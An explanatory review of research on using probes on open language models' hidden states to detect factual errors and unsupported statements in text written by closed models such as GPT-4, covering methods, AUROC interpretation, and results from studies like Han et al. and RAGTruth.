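# Whether probes trained on one model's hidden states transfer to closed-source models' outputs

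## How can a probe say anything about a model whose hidden states are secret?

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from a language model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes while it processes that text. Researchers have trained probes to tell true statements from false ones and to find sentences in a summary that the original article does not support. Probing requires access to these hidden states, but the companies behind GPT, Claude and Gemini sell access to text only. An outsider can still check a closed model's text by running it through a second model, one whose weights anyone can download, and probing that model instead. The model that wrote the text is the generator, and the one that processes it is the observer, though some papers call the observer a proxy, an analyzer or an encoder.

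### Hidden states and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, each of which changes every token's vector by mixing in information from earlier tokens and doing a further calculation on the vector itself. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so a ten-token sentence produces 320 hidden states, or about 1.3 million numbers. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's vector to calculate a probability for every possible next token.

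A model that predicts the next words well should carry some trace in its hidden states of whether the last sentence was true, because that affects what is likely to come next. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) pointed out that a text that has just claimed that the sun orbits the Earth is likely to continue with a correction, while a text that states the fact correctly is more likely to move on to the other planets.

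A linear probe looks for such a trace with one formula:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is a hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The dot product w·h multiplies each entry of h by its weight and adds the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), turns any number z into one between 0 and 1. For example, 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes 0.88 and −2 becomes 0.12. To train the probe, researchers collect texts with known labels and adjust w and b, but not the language model, until p is high for the positive cases and low for the rest.

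Studies differ in what they use as h. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, gave their linear probe one token's hidden state at a time so that it could mark the exact words at fault. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in an answer to get one score for the whole answer. They deliberately kept the probe linear because a classifier with several layers can compute the answer itself, which makes it hard to tell what the hidden states contained.

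### What a closed model's interface returns

OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for its main programming interface, lists the extra outputs a developer can request along with the text. The list includes search results, the output of any code the model ran, and the log-probabilities of each token and of the most likely alternatives. It also includes the model's reasoning tokens, though only in encrypted form, but not its hidden states. Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* that Google's Gemini models had also begun to return token probabilities on its Vertex AI platform, but newer models may not return them. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none, while the older 2.5 Flash still did.

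Token probabilities come closest to showing what happens inside a closed model, but raw probabilities are a poor guide to truth. Azaria and Mitchell found that OPT-6.7b, another open model from Meta, assigned "The Earth is flat" a probability roughly 18,000 times higher than "The world is round and rotates". Sentence probability depends heavily on length and on how common the words are, so a familiar falsehood can easily get a higher probability than a truth worded unusually.

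### The reading pass

CH-Wang and colleagues warned in 2023 that if language models kept moving behind closed interfaces, people without privileged access could not probe them. Their paper also describes the operation that observer methods rely on.

When a model writes, it computes hidden states for the text so far, picks a next token, appends it and repeats. The hidden state at any token depends only on the prompt and the tokens up to that point, not on whether the model picked those tokens or someone pasted them in. Anyone with the weights can therefore feed in a prompt and a finished answer together and collect every hidden state in a single pass, without generating any text. CH-Wang and colleagues call this forced decoding.

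Running a text and its complete prompt through the model that wrote it reconstructs the hidden states from the time of writing. If a different model processes the text, the hidden states are that model's own. For example, a probe applied while Llama processes GPT-4's answer works from Llama's hidden states, and the pass recovers nothing of what went on inside GPT-4.

Observer probing then runs as follows.

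1. Collect answers with labels, for instance "supported" or "unsupported".
2. Put each answer into the observer, together with the question and any source documents the generator had. The observer splits the text into its own tokens.
3. Take the hidden states at a chosen layer, usually for the answer's tokens only.
4. Fit w and b to the labels.
5. For a new answer, repeat the pass on the same observer and apply the formula.

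Rathmayr and colleagues follow this recipe closely. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) had already put a linear probe on a frozen observer, with one set of 1,000 news summaries from the closed model gpt-4.1-mini, though Rathmayr and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier work that probed a model other than the generator. Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, also read other models' answers, including GPT-4's, through small open models. Their detector is more complex than a probe, because it combines eighteen kinds of measurement, such as how much the observer attends to the source document, in a stack of several classifiers. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, used open models as both observers and generators, which let them compare the hidden states of the two.

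The observer may have less information than the generator had. A company's hidden instructions to its model, or the reasoning that OpenAI returns only in encrypted form, can shape an answer even though the person running the check can't read them.

### Three things called "transfer"

Papers use "transfer" for at least three procedures, and they differ in whose hidden states they require.

| Procedure | What crosses from one model to another | Hidden states needed | Possible for an outsider with a closed generator? |
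|---|---|---|---|
| Observer probing | Finished text, for judgement | The observer's | Yes |
| Classifier transfer | The trained weights w and b | Both models' | No |
| Label reuse | Annotated text, for training | Those of the model that gets the new probe | Yes, if that model is open |

An outsider can't use classifier transfer, which would mean fitting a probe on Llama and applying the same weights inside GPT, because it requires access to GPT's hidden states. A company could try it on its own closed model, and anyone could try it between two open models, but it would be difficult. The observers that Rathmayr and colleagues used have hidden states of between 2,048 and 5,120 numbers, and a probe with 2,048 weights can't be applied to a hidden state of 5,120 numbers. Even if the lengths match, the seventeenth number in one model need not represent the same thing as the seventeenth in another.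 Rathmayr and colleagues expected a probe to fail on a different observer, but they did not test this. Proposed remedies include relative representations, which describe each example by its angles to a fixed set of anchor examples.

Label reuse reduces the need for expensive human annotation. Once people have marked the errors in one model's text, that text can be used to train a probe on any model that can process it. CH-Wang and colleagues had annotators mark answers from Llama 2 13B, then used the same answers to train new probes on the 7B and 70B versions. They found no statistically significant change in detection.

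Observer probing and label reuse often occur together, because a team that wants to judge GPT-4's answers has good reason to train its probe on annotated GPT-4 answers. But each can occur without the other. A team might use GPT-4's annotated mistakes to train a probe on its own Llama's hidden states, then use the probe only to monitor what Llama writes. This is label reuse without observer probing. For observer probing without label reuse, the team could train the probe on true and false sentences written by people and then use it to judge GPT-4's answers.

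### Four things a probe can look for

The word "hallucination" covers several different faults, and a probe learns whichever one its labels describe.

A factual error is a claim that is false in the world, whatever the prompt contained. Fact-checkers supply the labels.

A statement is unsupported if the generator's source documents do not back it, and it may well be true. In an example from CH-Wang and colleagues, a passage describes a man who buys his wife a Nubian goat. A summary that adds that the Nubian is a British breed is correct, but the passage doesn't support it. To produce many such cases, they sometimes edited the source and left the reply unchanged. For example, a reply that calls Elvis one of the most famous musicians of the 20th century becomes unsupported when the source is changed to describe him as one of the least known. A supported statement can also be false, as when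 a summary repeats a mistake in its source.

The generator's uncertainty is how much its answers would vary if someone asked it the same question many times. Researchers commonly measure it with semantic entropy, which is based on how much several sampled answers disagree in meaning, and some train probes to predict semantic entropy from a single answer. Azaria and Mitchell describe how uncertainty can produce an error: a model that has written that the Moroccan town of Tiztoutine "has a population of" must now give a number, and if it never learned one it will guess. The guess could still be correct by luck, and a model that repeats a popular misconception every time would be wrong with very little uncertainty.

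A statement is a lie only if the model that generated it represents it as false. A fact-check cannot distinguish a lie from a sincere mistake, so labeling a statement as a lie requires evidence about the generating model's internal state, or a setup in which someone instructed that model to deceive.

These distinctions largely explain how a probe can work without the generator's hidden states. Factual errors and unsupported statements are mismatches between a text and something outside the generator, either the world or a document. A second model that has the text and either the document or enough knowledge of the world has what it needs to detect the mismatch. Singh and colleagues justify their method on the grounds that how well an answer fits its source does not depend on who wrote it. Uncertainty and lying, however, are facts about the generator, and the finished text may or may not contain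 signs of them.

### How to read an AUROC

Most results in this field are given as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which many papers call AUC. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

Suppose a probe for factual errors scores five claims. The two false claims score 0.9 and 0.4, and the three true claims score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each false claim with each true one gives six pairs. The false claim scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so five of the six are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores would average 0.5, and a perfect ranking gets 1.0.

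An AUROC of 0.83 describes how well the probe ranks false claims against true ones, not how often it is right. Its accuracy depends on the threshold someone chooses for acting on the scores. With a threshold of 0.5, this probe flags one false claim and one true one, misses the other false claim, and gets three of five right. With a threshold of 0.35, it gets four right, although the ranking and therefore the AUROC are the same. AUROC is thus convenient for comparing methods whose scores run on different scales, but a probe with a good AUROC can still lead to poor decisions.

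### The first truth classifier, and whose text it judged

Much of this work goes back to Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 paper. Their classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers rather than a linear probe. They composed 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, using tables for five of them. For example, they used the row for hydrogen to write "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" and took a number from another element's row for the false version. They fed each sentence to the model, recorded its hidden states, then trained the classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, average accuracy was 71% with OPT-6.7b and 83% with Llama 2 7B, compared with 50% for guessing.

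Neither model had written any of those sentences. The only test on a model's own writing used 245 statements by OPT-6.7b, about 4% of all the sentences in the study, and there was no such test for Llama. On OPT's own statements, accuracy ranged from 56% to 64% depending on the layer, and the best AUROC was 0.76. The threshold was part of the problem, since the classifier labeled about 70% of the statements true when fewer than half were. When Azaria and Mitchell used some of the statements to set a stricter threshold and tested on the rest, the best accuracy rose to 71%. They also asked GPT-4 which statements were true, and it got 84% right without access to OPT's hidden states.

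The early evidence for truth classifiers came mostly from models reading statements. Despite the "lying" in the title of Azaria and Mitchell's paper, it concerned factual error, because the labels recorded whether a statement was true, not whether OPT or Llama took it to be true. Azaria and Mitchell hoped that testing on an unseen topic would force the classifier to pick up the model's internal belief. But Levinstein and Herrmann soon found that the classifier, trained only on affirmative sentences, failed on negated ones, as *Truth is Universal* (2024) recounts.

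The study includes a small, early test of using an open model's hidden states to judge a closed model's text. The sixth topic, 612 sentences of general science, came from ChatGPT, which supplied well-known facts and then, on request, their opposites. Two people checked the sentences and removed the doubtful ones. With this topic held out of training, the classifier reached 83% accuracy on Llama's hidden states and 68% on OPT's, using the layer with the best average accuracy for each model. Most of the false sentences were simple reversals of familiar facts, such as ice sinking in water, whereas the mistakes a closed model makes by accident tend to be less obvious.

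## How well do probes on open models judge factual claims written by closed models?

The false ChatGPT sentences in Azaria and Mitchell's study were false because the researchers had asked for falsehoods. Han, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, tested probes on the mistakes that closed models make unprompted when they write short biographies. On text by GPT-4o-mini, a small closed model that OpenAI released in 2024, their best AUROC was 0.708, with Llama 3.1 405B as the observer. With a 3B Llama it was 0.625. (The B stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model.)

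### From a biography to a list of claims

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so Han and colleagues score each statement separately. In their example, a model's biography of the linguist Alexander Vovin correctly lists a 2009 prize from the Japan Foundation but incorrectly lists a professorship at the University of California, Davis. Their procedure has five steps.

1. The generator writes an answer of at most 512 tokens.
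2. GPT-4o-mini splits the answer into atomic claims, each stating a single fact, and rewrites every claim so that it makes sense alone. For example, it replaces "he" with Vovin's name.
3. An open model processes the rewritten claim without the rest of the answer, and the researchers record its hidden states.
4. An automatic checker labels the claim true or false, using web searches for the training claims and Wikipedia for the test claims.
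5. The researchers fit a classifier that predicts the label from the hidden states.

To score a new answer, they repeat steps 2 and 3, apply the classifier, and color each passage of the original text by its claim's score. The false claim that Vovin was a fellow of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences got a 0.48 probability of being true.

They tried two classifiers. One is the linear probe with an added penalty on its weights. Training looks for the weights that minimize

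average prediction error + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

where d is the length of the hidden state and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because every nonzero weight adds to the total, training pushes most weights to exactly zero and leaves a probe that uses only a few of the thousands of numbers. The other classifier, XGBoost, builds up to 1,000 small decision trees in sequence, each of which corrects errors left by the trees before it. It did only slightly better. On held-out training topics with Llama 3.1 8B, the best AUROC from a single layer was 0.800 for XGBoost and 0.794 for the linear probe.

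The choice of token mattered far more. In the same model, probes scored 0.797 on the last token of a claim, 0.771 on the second-last and 0.551 on the first. The hidden state can reflect the whole claim only at the last token.

For training, each Llama answered prompts from LongFact, which covers many subjects. The test used biographies of 30 people from FActScore, a 2023 benchmark by Min and colleagues. The test therefore introduced a new kind of topic even when the generator stayed the same.

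### GPT-4o-mini's claims

| Observer | AUROC on its own claims | AUROC on GPT-4o-mini's claims | Share of above-chance signal kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.726 | 0.625 | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.736 | 0.653 | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.745 | 0.691 | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.758 | 0.708 | 80% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, counting only the part of each AUROC above 0.5 as signal. For the 405B model, that part is 0.258 on its own claims and 0.208 on GPT-4o-mini's, or about 80% as much.

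Even a probe with the best of these AUROCs would be a rough filter. Suppose GPT-4o-mini writes 100 claims, 30 of them false, and the probe's scores for true and false claims follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.708, a threshold that catches 15 of the 30 false claims also flags about 15 of the 70 true ones, so about half the flagged claims are true. With the 3B observer's AUROC of 0.625, catching 15 false claims means flagging about 23 true ones.

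Larger observers did better, but they also had more training data. The 3B probe had 1,531 training claims, the 8B probe 3,374, the 70B probe 4,204 and the 405B probe 4,469. Han and colleagues say that probes on larger models need more claims to work well. That may be true, but the table doesn't separate the effect of a larger observer from that of a larger training set. The improvement from 70B to 405B may not be real, since the results differ by only 0.017, with reported margins of 0.016 and 0.011. The true uncertainty is probably larger than these margins, because the 1,386 test claims describe only 30 people, and a model that confuses one person with another will get many claims about that person wrong together.

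### What the drop measures

Neither AUROC column uses the generator's hidden states from the time of writing. GPT-4o-mini rewrote every claim, and the Llama then processed the new sentence without the original question or the surrounding text, so even in the first column the hidden states are not the ones the Llama computed when it wrote the biography. In effect, the first column is also observer probing, with the same model as observer and generator. The drop between the columns shows what happens when the writer changes, not how much better a probe would do with access to GPT-4o-mini's hidden states.

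Han and colleagues call the results on the models' own claims "in-domain", which suggests that the topic changed between training and testing only for GPT-4o-mini's claims. But they describe training the probes on LongFact and testing them on biographies in both cases. The numbers fit that description better than the label. The table gives an AUROC of 0.736 for the 8B model, which is much closer to the 0.750 on biographies in a separate plot than to the 0.800 on held-out LongFact claims. If the description is right, the change of topic affects both columns and can't by itself explain the gap between them.

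The test sets differ in their claims as well as in who wrote them, though. Each Llama was tested on between 1,732 and 2,138 of its own claims, and GPT-4o-mini on a separate set of 1,386. If GPT-4o-mini makes fewer crude mistakes than a 3B Llama, its false claims will be harder to detect, whichever model is the observer. A cleaner design would keep the facts the same and change only the writer, for instance by having two models make the same mistake about the same person.

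### ChatGPT, InstructGPT and Perplexity

Han and colleagues also tested their probes on the FActScore study's claims from three other closed systems. Human annotators labeled these claims, so a probe can't do well on them merely by learning an automatic checker's labeling patterns.

| Observer | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.692 | 0.689 | 0.623 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.732 | 0.698 | 0.628 |
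| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.701 | 0.650 | 0.605 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.612 | 0.604 | 0.551 |

The 8B Llama does best on all three systems, and the 70B Llama scores below the 3B on two of them. This casts doubt on the steady improvement with size in the GPT-4o-mini results, especially since the margins here are only about 0.01. Singh and colleagues likewise found that observer size made little difference when they checked answers against source documents. Model family seems to matter more. Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, scores 0.08 to 0.12 below the similarly sized Llama, although its probe was trained on less than half as many claims.

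All the observers do worst on answers from Perplexity, which searches the web before answering. Its mistakes may come from bad or misread pages about obscure details, and an observer that never learned those details has little to check the claims against. Han and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

The three systems in the table date from 2023 or earlier and GPT-4o-mini from 2024, so the results may not carry over to the closed models people use now.

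### Probes on one Llama, text by another

The same researchers ran the experiment between open models, where both the observer and the generator were Llamas.

| Observer | Text by 3B | Text by 8B | Text by 70B | Text by 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.726 | 0.722 | 0.710 | 0.700 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 0.741 | 0.720 | 0.767 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | – | – | 0.745 | 0.773 |

The 3B probe scores only 0.026 lower on claims by the 405B model, which is more than a hundred times larger, than on claims by its own model. The 8B and 70B probes score higher on the 405B model's claims than on those of their own models, and slightly higher than the 405B model's own probe, which reached 0.758. But on text by the 8B and 70B Llamas, the writing model's own probe beats those on smaller Llamas by 0.02 to 0.04, so the table shows no consistent advantage for either the writing model's own probe or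 another model's.

The small differences in these tables don't support strong conclusions. Han and colleagues report the 8B probe's AUROC on its own biographies as 0.736, 0.741 and 0.750 in three places, so a gap of one or two hundredths could come from the choice of layer or classifier.

The gap between Llama text and GPT-4o-mini text is much bigger than that. The 8B observer scores 0.767 on claims by the 405B Llama and 0.653 on claims by GPT-4o-mini. A fully universal signal shouldn't weaken this much when the text comes from another company's model, though Han and colleagues attribute transfer to "fairly universal representations of factuality" shared across language models. The Llama models may have learned from similar data and so have similar gaps in their knowledge, or GPT-4o-mini's mistakes may have been harder to detect. The experiment has only one closed generator with this kind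 of labeling, which is too few to choose between these explanations.

### What the rewriting takes away

Closed and open models differ in tone, formatting and sentence length, and any of these could make a probe trained on one model's prose less accurate. Few of these differences reach the probe in this study, because GPT-4o-mini turns everything into short declarative sentences. Han and colleagues credit part of their success to this uniform format, in which, for example, a claim always ends with punctuation. They measured transfer between sets of facts written in the same style. The study doesn't test the harder task of judging raw paragraphs from a closed model.

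Rewriting closed-model text before probing it is reasonable, but it adds a second closed model and another source of error. If GPT-4o-mini drops a qualification or attaches a date to the wrong event, the probe will judge a claim the original text didn't make. Han and colleagues list this dependence on GPT-4o-mini among their limitations. They also note that scoring claims one at a time leaves out the links between them. For example, a biography that gets a person's profession wrong will probably get the employer and the awards wrong too.

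Rewriting also preserves the type of claim, which a probe could use to predict falsehood without checking facts, because some types are false more often than others. Language models tend to get a person's country right and to invent awards and dates, so a classifier with no information about the people described could still beat guessing by flagging every award. That rule would transfer well to ChatGPT or GPT-4o-mini if those models invent awards too. Training another classifier on the words of the claims alone would measure this effect, but Han and colleagues don't report doing so.

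Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much hidden states add to other predictors of error. They had Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B answer cybersecurity questions, then predicted the errors from the text of the answers, the prompt, token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples. Adding hidden states improved the AUROC by about 0.004 when the models had to recall catalog numbers and by 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. In the recall task, knowing which catalog number Qwen had written was enough for an AUROC of 0.983, which left almost no room for improvement. The figures don't carry over directly, because the hidden states came from the same models that wrote the answers, and biographies have no comparable list of valid entries. But they show that a high AUROC from a probe doesn't establish that the hidden states contributed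 anything beyond the text.

Han and colleagues have one piece of evidence that their probes pick up more than the type of claim. They found five numbers in Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states that differed on average between true and false claims, though with a lot of overlap. One of them averaged 0.32 for true claims and 0.21 for false ones, with a spread of about 0.2 in each group. While the model was writing, they held all five at values from the far end of the range for true claims (0.73 for that one). The share of correct claims in ten biographies rose from 60% to 66%. A measure on LongFact that also rewards completeness rose from 0.588 to 0.622, so the improvement did not come only from the model saying less. This links the five numbers to accuracy in Llama's own writing, but it doesn't show whether they account for the probes' results when Llama processes a claim by GPT-4o-mini.

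### Whether the scores are probabilities

Han and colleagues describe their probes as well calibrated, which normally means, for example, that about 80% of claims scored near 0.8 are true. Their evidence is a different measurement, the accuracy of the claims that remain after they discard those with the lowest scores. As they discard more claims, accuracy rises for Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and for Gemma 2 9B. For Llama 3.2 3B, discarding by score improves on random discarding only after more than 70% of the claims have been removed.

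Such a curve depends only on how the scores rank the claims. If the scores were accurate probabilities, halving them all would leave the curve unchanged, but a claim with a 90% chance of being true would then score 0.45. The results show that the highest-scoring claims are the most reliable, which is useful for deciding what a person should check first, but they don't show that a claim scored 0.8 has an 80% chance of being true.

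Han and colleagues plotted these curves only for models judging their own claims, and the share of true claims ranged from 34% for the 3B Llama to 71% for the 70B. A threshold set on one of these models could work badly on a closed model with a different error rate. Using the scores as probabilities on a closed model's text would require some labeled text from that model.

### Cheaper than sampling, but not clearly better

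The main rivals of claim-level probes ask the generator the same thing several times and check whether its answers agree. For long answers, researchers compute semantic entropy from the generator's answers to questions about each claim. Self-consistency generates the whole biography again several times and counts how many versions support the claim:

score(c) = (number of sampled answers that support c) / (number of sampled answers)

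Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024) refined this count in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*. They draw a graph that connects each answer to the claims it supports, then score each claim by its closeness centrality, which is higher when fewer steps separate the claim from everything else in the graph. A claim that appears in two answers full of widely shared claims gets a better score than one that appears in two answers whose other claims are rarely shared, although the plain count is the same.

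Han and colleagues compared these methods with their probes on biographies by three Llamas and Gemma 2 9B. The probes beat semantic entropy and two methods in which the generator judges its own claims. They did about as well as closeness centrality and as self-consistency combined with the model's stated confidence. A probe needs one pass through the observer for each claim, while the computation for the sampling methods grows roughly with the square of the number of samples. For the 405B Llama, closeness centrality with ten samples took about a hundred times as much computation as the probe. The researchers ran semantic entropy on only a fifth of the test claims because it took so much computation.

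The hundredfold saving excludes some costs. All of the methods need GPT-4o-mini to split the answers into claims, and including that shared cost would reduce the ratio. Probes also need a small amount of labeled training data. Han and colleagues put the price of web-based labels at about $6.60 per thousand claims, or roughly $30 for their largest training set.

Their comparison covers only text from open models. Sampling also works on closed models because it requires only text, and Jiang and colleagues had already tried it on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with FActScore biographies. With five samples, closeness centrality reached an AUROC of 0.892 on GPT-3.5 and 0.843 on GPT-4, and self-consistency reached 0.835 and 0.812. All four scores are higher than the 0.60 to 0.73 that Han and colleagues' Llama probes got on closed-model text.

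The two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable, however. Jiang and colleagues pooled the claims from five versions of each biography, four of them sampled with extra randomness. That pool probably contains many claims that appear in only one version, and a test of agreement catches those most easily. The researchers also left out people with short Wikipedia pages and used GPT-4-Turbo to label the claims. Their closeness method had an AUROC of 0.857 or more on Llama 3 70B, but in Han and colleagues' test with Llama 3.1 70B it did only about as well as a probe that scored 0.745. Because the same method scored about 0.1 lower in the second study, much of the apparent advantage of sampling may come from the choice of claims. Settling this would require running both methods on the same claims from a closed model.

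### Just asking

An even simpler alternative to a probe is to give a model the claim and ask whether it is true. *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods using Llama 3 8B and its own claims. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of true claims a method accepts and the share of false claims it catches. A probe trained and tested on biographies scored 77.0%, and a plain true-or-false question scored 72.3%. When the probe was trained on LongFact and tested on biographies, as in Han and colleagues' work, it scored 71.1%, slightly below the question. Asking Llama to write out its reasoning before answering scored 74.8% without any training.

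Not every study finds that asking a model works better than probing it. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), models asked about their own long answers reached AUROCs of only 0.58 to 0.68, and Rathmayr and colleagues found that probes were far better at comparing an answer with its sources. Results evidently depend heavily on the wording of the question and the material being judged. Han and colleagues did not report this comparison for text from closed models, so it is unclear whether their observer models would have done as well by simply answering "true" or "false".

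The most similar later test of claim-level probes includes claims by GPT-3, a closed model. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) trained probes on claims that Llama 3.1 8B wrote in answer to questions about both famous and obscure subjects. They then tested the probes on nine datasets of claims from people, fill-in templates and several language models. The GPT-3 claims make up one of these datasets. As in Han and colleagues' study, the observer model receives only the claim.

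The researchers' own method, INTRA, takes a weighted average of the hidden states of all the tokens in a claim, using learned weights. It fits a linear probe to this average at each of the middle layers, then combines the layers' scores into one. With Llama 3.1 8B as the observer, INTRA reached an average AUROC of 0.777, compared with 0.747 when the researchers prompted the same model with ten examples and asked it to reason about the claim. With Ministral 8B and Phi-4-mini as observers, INTRA's advantage over prompting was less than 0.01. A single-layer probe modeled on Azaria and Mitchell's did worse than prompting on all three observers.

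These averages include some easy template sentences, such as statements about which country a city is in, and only one of the nine datasets comes from a closed model, so they mostly measure performance on text that closed models didn't write. They do support the idea that a probe can judge claims its observer model didn't write. INTRA also matched the average AUROC of the same Llama model given Google search results, in about a twentieth of the computing time.

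Vazhentsev and colleagues also had GPT-4.1, a much larger closed model, judge the claims without search, and it averaged 0.840. The trained probes beat it only on the dataset closest to their training claims. Anyone who already uses GPT-4o-mini to split a closed model's answers into claims could also have a stronger model judge them. That would cost more than running a probe on an 8B observer, but GPT-4.1 was considerably more accurate on this benchmark.

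## How well do they judge whether a closed model's answer is supported by its source documents?

Developers often use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program adds documents, such as search results or company records, to the prompt along with the question, and a language model answers from them. An observer can judge these answers more easily than biographies, because its input contains both the sources and the answer.

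Probes seem to work better on this task than on checking factual claims. With a 14B observer, Rathmayr and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.811 on answers by GPT-4 and 0.824 on answers by GPT-3.5, while Han and colleagues' Llama probes got 0.60 to 0.73 on factual claims by closed models. The check requires the documents the generator had, which a system's developer normally has but an outsider who sees only the answer may not.

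### The labels in RAGTruth

Most of this work uses *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 17,790 labeled answers from six models given the same 2,965 tasks. The models answered 989 everyday questions using three web passages per question, wrote descriptions of restaurants and nightlife businesses from 1,033 records, and summarized 943 news articles. The two closed models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The others were Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2.

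Annotators marked the exact words in each answer that the source contradicted or did not support. In one example, the passage says the best 3D ultrasound pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks of pregnancy, but the answer recommends 20 to 32 weeks. Two people labeled every answer. They agreed 91.8% of the time on whether an answer contained an error and 78.8% of the time on which words were wrong. A third review dealt with the larger disagreements.

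The labels mark unsupported details as errors even when the details are true. They also mark it as an error if an answer says a business has no outdoor seating when that field in the business's record is empty. A detector trained on these labels learns this strict convention along with the general idea of support.

Annotators found errors in 43% of all RAGTruth answers, but in only about 14% of those by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Errors appeared in 69% of the business descriptions, compared with about 30% of answers for the other two kinds of task. RAGTruth reserves 450 tasks, or 2,700 answers, for testing and leaves 15,090 answers for training.

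### Errors made to order

*A Single Direction of Truth* reported much higher scores than anyone has achieved on RAGTruth, but the errors were ones the researchers had asked for. They had GPT-4.1-mini replace one sentence of a correct news summary, with instructions either to keep to the article or to add an invented detail. They made 1,000 examples this way from CNN and Daily Mail articles and 1,000 from BBC articles. For a third set, ContraTales, o4-mini, another closed OpenAI model, wrote two possible endings for each short story. In one story, Jack has been bald for ten years and goes to the barber for either scalp oil or a haircut.

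The observers were Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2B, 9B and 27B parameters. A linear probe took the hidden state at the last full stop. The researchers measured performance by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that really are unsupported) with recall (the share of unsupported texts that get flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The probe reached 0.99 on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries and 0.97 on the BBC ones. On ContraTales it reached 0.75 with the 9B observer and 0.84 with the 27B. If half the endings are contradictory, as the design suggests, flagging every story would score 0.67, so 0.75 is a modest result, though still better than the 0.66 from measuring word overlap with the source. Training the 9B model further on 1,000 correct stories raised its probe's score to 0.89 without new error labels.

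The near-perfect news scores probably overstate how well the method would work on accidental errors. A model told to invent something may write in a recognizable way, and *A Single Direction of Truth* acknowledges that such artifacts could inflate its results. The probe still worked when trained on one news set and tested on the other, while word overlap fell from 0.78 to 0.42. But the same model wrote both sets from the same prompts, so they could share artifacts.

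The researchers also tested whether the probe's weights, treated as a direction in the space of hidden states, affect what a model writes. They added the direction to a layer-10 hidden state of Gemma 2 2B as it began to summarize an article:

new h = h + α · w/‖w‖

Because w is divided by its length ‖w‖, α sets the size of the push. GPT-4.1 judged that 86% of the summaries contained unsupported content with α at +60, and 35% with α at −60. But the push toward supported text also made the model repeat itself, with a repetition rate of 84% at −60 and below 5% at +60. When the researchers ran a similar probe over a million excerpts of ordinary text, repetitive passages got the lowest scores, meaning the most "supported". The direction may therefore partly distinguish repeated wording from new wording, which a good summary also needs, because exact repetition adds nothing unsupported.

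### Detectors built from many measurements

Singh and colleagues trained their stack of classifiers on RAGTruth and four other datasets. The stack uses eighteen kinds of measurement, and the most important concern attention, the mechanism by which each token takes in information from earlier tokens. Each layer of a model has many attention heads, which distribute their attention differently. They recorded how much each head attended to the source document while the observer processed the answer, and how widely that attention was spread. These two kinds of measurement accounted for more than 88% of the importance in one of the classifiers.

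Other measurements cover the size of the hidden states, the output of the layers' feed-forward blocks (the part of each layer that works on one token at a time), and how early the observer settles on its next-word prediction. Three more track attention to the source from one answer token to the next, to catch a single ungrounded word or a gradual drift from the document. Two use only the text, measuring the answer's length relative to the source and the word overlap between them. The eighth comes from HHEM, a separate hallucination detector made by the company Vectara, so the final score doesn't show how well the observer's internal signals work on their own.

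The best AUROCs on RAGTruth ranged from 0.814 to 0.837 across seven observer models with 0.5B to 9B parameters. The smallest observer scored 0.825, and a 3B Llama did slightly better than an 8B one.

The same study gives an AUROC of 0.849 for GPT-4, but that number doesn't measure performance on GPT-4's answers. The processed data no longer recorded which model had written each answer, so Singh and colleagues divided the answers into six artificial groups of 377 and gave each group a generator's name. The resulting 2,262 answers are almost exactly 15% of RAGTruth's training portion, which suggests that they tested on part of it rather than on the official test set. Such a random split would also put answers to the same questions, written by different models, in both the training and test data.

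Singh and colleagues say their method beats ReDeEP, an earlier detector, by 7.4 to 10.3 percentage points of AUROC. ReDeEP uses the generator's own internals to compare how much it relies on the source and on stored knowledge. But Singh and colleagues compare their results on a mixture of generators with a published ReDeEP score of 0.733, which came from a single Llama model's answers. Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025), in *LUMINA*, reran ReDeEP on four open models separately and got between 0.73 and 0.81, so its score depends heavily on which model wrote the answers, and the real advantage could be much smaller than ten points.

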